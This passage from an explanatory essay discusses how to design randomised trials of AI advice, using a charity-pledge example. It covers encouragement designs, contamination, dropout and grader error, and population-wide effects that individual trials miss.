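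The same method could be used to study people who consult an AI in their own time. In an encouragement design, researchers randomise an encouragement to do something, rather than the thing itself, as *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) explains. Suppose the website emails a random half of its sponsors a link to an AI adviser. In the emailed half, 60 percent consult an AI and the average payment is £62. In the other half, 20 percent consult one anyway and the average payment is £60. The email raised payments by £2 on average, but it can have done so only through the 40 people in 100 whom it led to consult an AI. As Ren (2021), in *Model-assisted complier average treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments with non-compliance*, sets out, the effect on those people is a ratio:

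Effect on those who respond = difference in outcome / difference in use = £2 / 0.4 = £5

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used this calculation in a trial that offered randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17.1 percent of them used it. The estimated effects on users, including a rise of 16.1 percentage points in diagnostic testing, were about five times the effects of being offered access.

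The ratio is correct only if the email goes to people at random and changes how many of them consult an AI. It also requires that nobody does the opposite of what the email suggests, for example by avoiding the AI because the website recommended it. One sponsor's email must not affect what another sponsor pays, and the email must affect payments only by getting people to consult an AI. This last assumption is the most likely to fail, because any email from the website would remind Owen of his pledge. If the reminder alone raised the average payment by £1, the advice would account for only the other £1, and its true effect on those who respond would be £2.50, not £5. The website could deal with this by sending the other half an equally long reminder that does not mention AI.

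An encouragement design also needs far more people. To detect an effect of £5 on those who respond to the encouragement, the trial has to detect a difference of £2 between the two halves, which takes about 2,450 people in each half before any adjustment for a first choice. The result applies only to people who would consult an AI if encouraged but not otherwise. This excludes people who already ask a chatbot about everything, who may be the ones a regulator worries about most.

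### How the trial could go wrong

Some failures hide a real effect and others create a false one, so it helps to know the likely direction of each.

| What goes wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|
| People in the group without advice consult a chatbot anyway | Any benefit or harm looks smaller |
| Sponsors discuss the advice with each other | Any benefit or harm looks smaller |
| Sponsors give answers to please the researchers | The advice looks more effective |
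| People who ignored the advice drop out | The advice looks more effective |
| Sponsors expect AI to help them | The AI looks better on ratings |
| An automated grader makes random mistakes | Differences between groups look smaller |
| An automated grader prefers AI-like writing | The AI looks better |

Secret use of chatbots is hard to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, points out that people without access to the AI under study can use another one after hours, or come across AI text in ordinary search results. Some participants also use AI to take part in online studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a check in which 45 percent of participants showed signs of possibly doing so. If 30 percent of the people without advice consulted a similar chatbot, a true effect of £5 would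 look like £3.50. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using a chatbot without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but excluding data is risky because the people who sought advice may have been the most torn. The researchers could instead keep everyone's data and divide the measured effect by the difference in chatbot use between the groups, as in the encouragement design, which here gives £3.50 / 0.7 = £5.

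Levitt's coin-toss study gives some idea of how much the wish to please researchers affects what people report. Two months after the toss, 61.4 percent of participants said they had followed the coin, while their friends and relatives put the figure at 58.0 percent. A coin that influenced nobody would still match 50 percent of decisions, so the estimated difference between people told to change and people told not to is twice the excess over 50, or 22.8 points by participants' reports and 16 points by their friends'. At six months the gap between the two sets of reports had reversed, so it may have been partly chance. Payment records keep the wish to please researchers from biasing the main outcome, but not endorsement.

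Dropout can bias results in the same direction. In Levitt's study, about 86 percent of participants whose friends said they had followed the coin completed the two-month survey, compared with 80 percent of those whose friends said they had not. Levitt estimates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95 percent of their participants, with no sign that dropout differed between groups. If 5 percent of a group is missing, the measured share that stands by its decisions can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points, but if 40 percent is missing, it can be wrong by as much as 40.

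The researchers would probably use a language model to read thousands of transcripts, for instance to check whether the question-asking AI had let slip a verdict. They should have people grade a sample as well. Maier and colleagues did this for a tenth of their chats and dropped five of the features they had planned to measure, because the model and the human coder agreed too rarely. Luettgau and colleagues trained a model on professionals' ratings of harmful advice. It was 96 percent accurate at telling safe advice from harmful, but only 70 percent accurate at placing advice on a five-level scale. If a grader gives the wrong yes-or-no answer at random with probability e, then

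Measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

A grader that is wrong 10 percent of the time would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 8. Mistakes that are more common in one group than another are worse, since they can create a difference where none exists.

### What a trial of individuals cannot detect

Even a trial that avoided all these problems would miss some effects of AI advice, because millions of people may consult the same few models.

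Some of these effects are too small to measure in practice. Maier and colleagues note that slight biases in advice could add up across a large population. If an adviser made people give 50p less per decision, a trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the effect, but total giving would fall by £5 million across ten million decisions.

Some effects come from everyone receiving the same advice. Suppose 1,000 sponsors learn that their runner's charity has changed its name, and each asks an adviser whether the pledge still stands. If human advisers get such questions wrong 10 percent of the time, about 100 sponsors hear the wrong answer, and the other 900 can correct many of them. An AI model that also gets 10 percent of questions wrong tends to give everybody the same answer, so either nearly all the sponsors hear the right answer or nearly all hear the wrong one. A trial that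 covered many different questions would find the two kinds of adviser equally accurate.

Shared advice may also reduce disagreement. The drop in disagreement that Conlon and Schwardmann found was probably good for their participants, whose accuracy on tasks with right answers rose by 0.12 standard deviations. On moral questions, though, a society may depend on its dissenters to notice when the majority is wrong, and a trial that scores each person separately doesn't measure this benefit.

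Advice can also change what a commitment means. If an AI told Owen that paying half was good enough, Bea would be £50 short and perhaps annoyed. If it told every sponsor the same thing, runners would learn to expect half, and a £100 pledge would come to mean £50. The trial can't detect this, because most of Bea's other sponsors aren't in it and she still expects people to pay in full.

Randomising whole workplaces or fundraising events, instead of individual sponsors, would capture some of these effects. Everyone in Bea's office could then have the adviser, and the researchers could see whether people there begin to treat pledges differently. Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion that, when a company releases a product in stages, researchers compare places that get it early with places that get it late. But people in the early and late places read the same news and talk to each other,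 and the late places soon get the product too, so researchers could still miss a change in norms that takes years.
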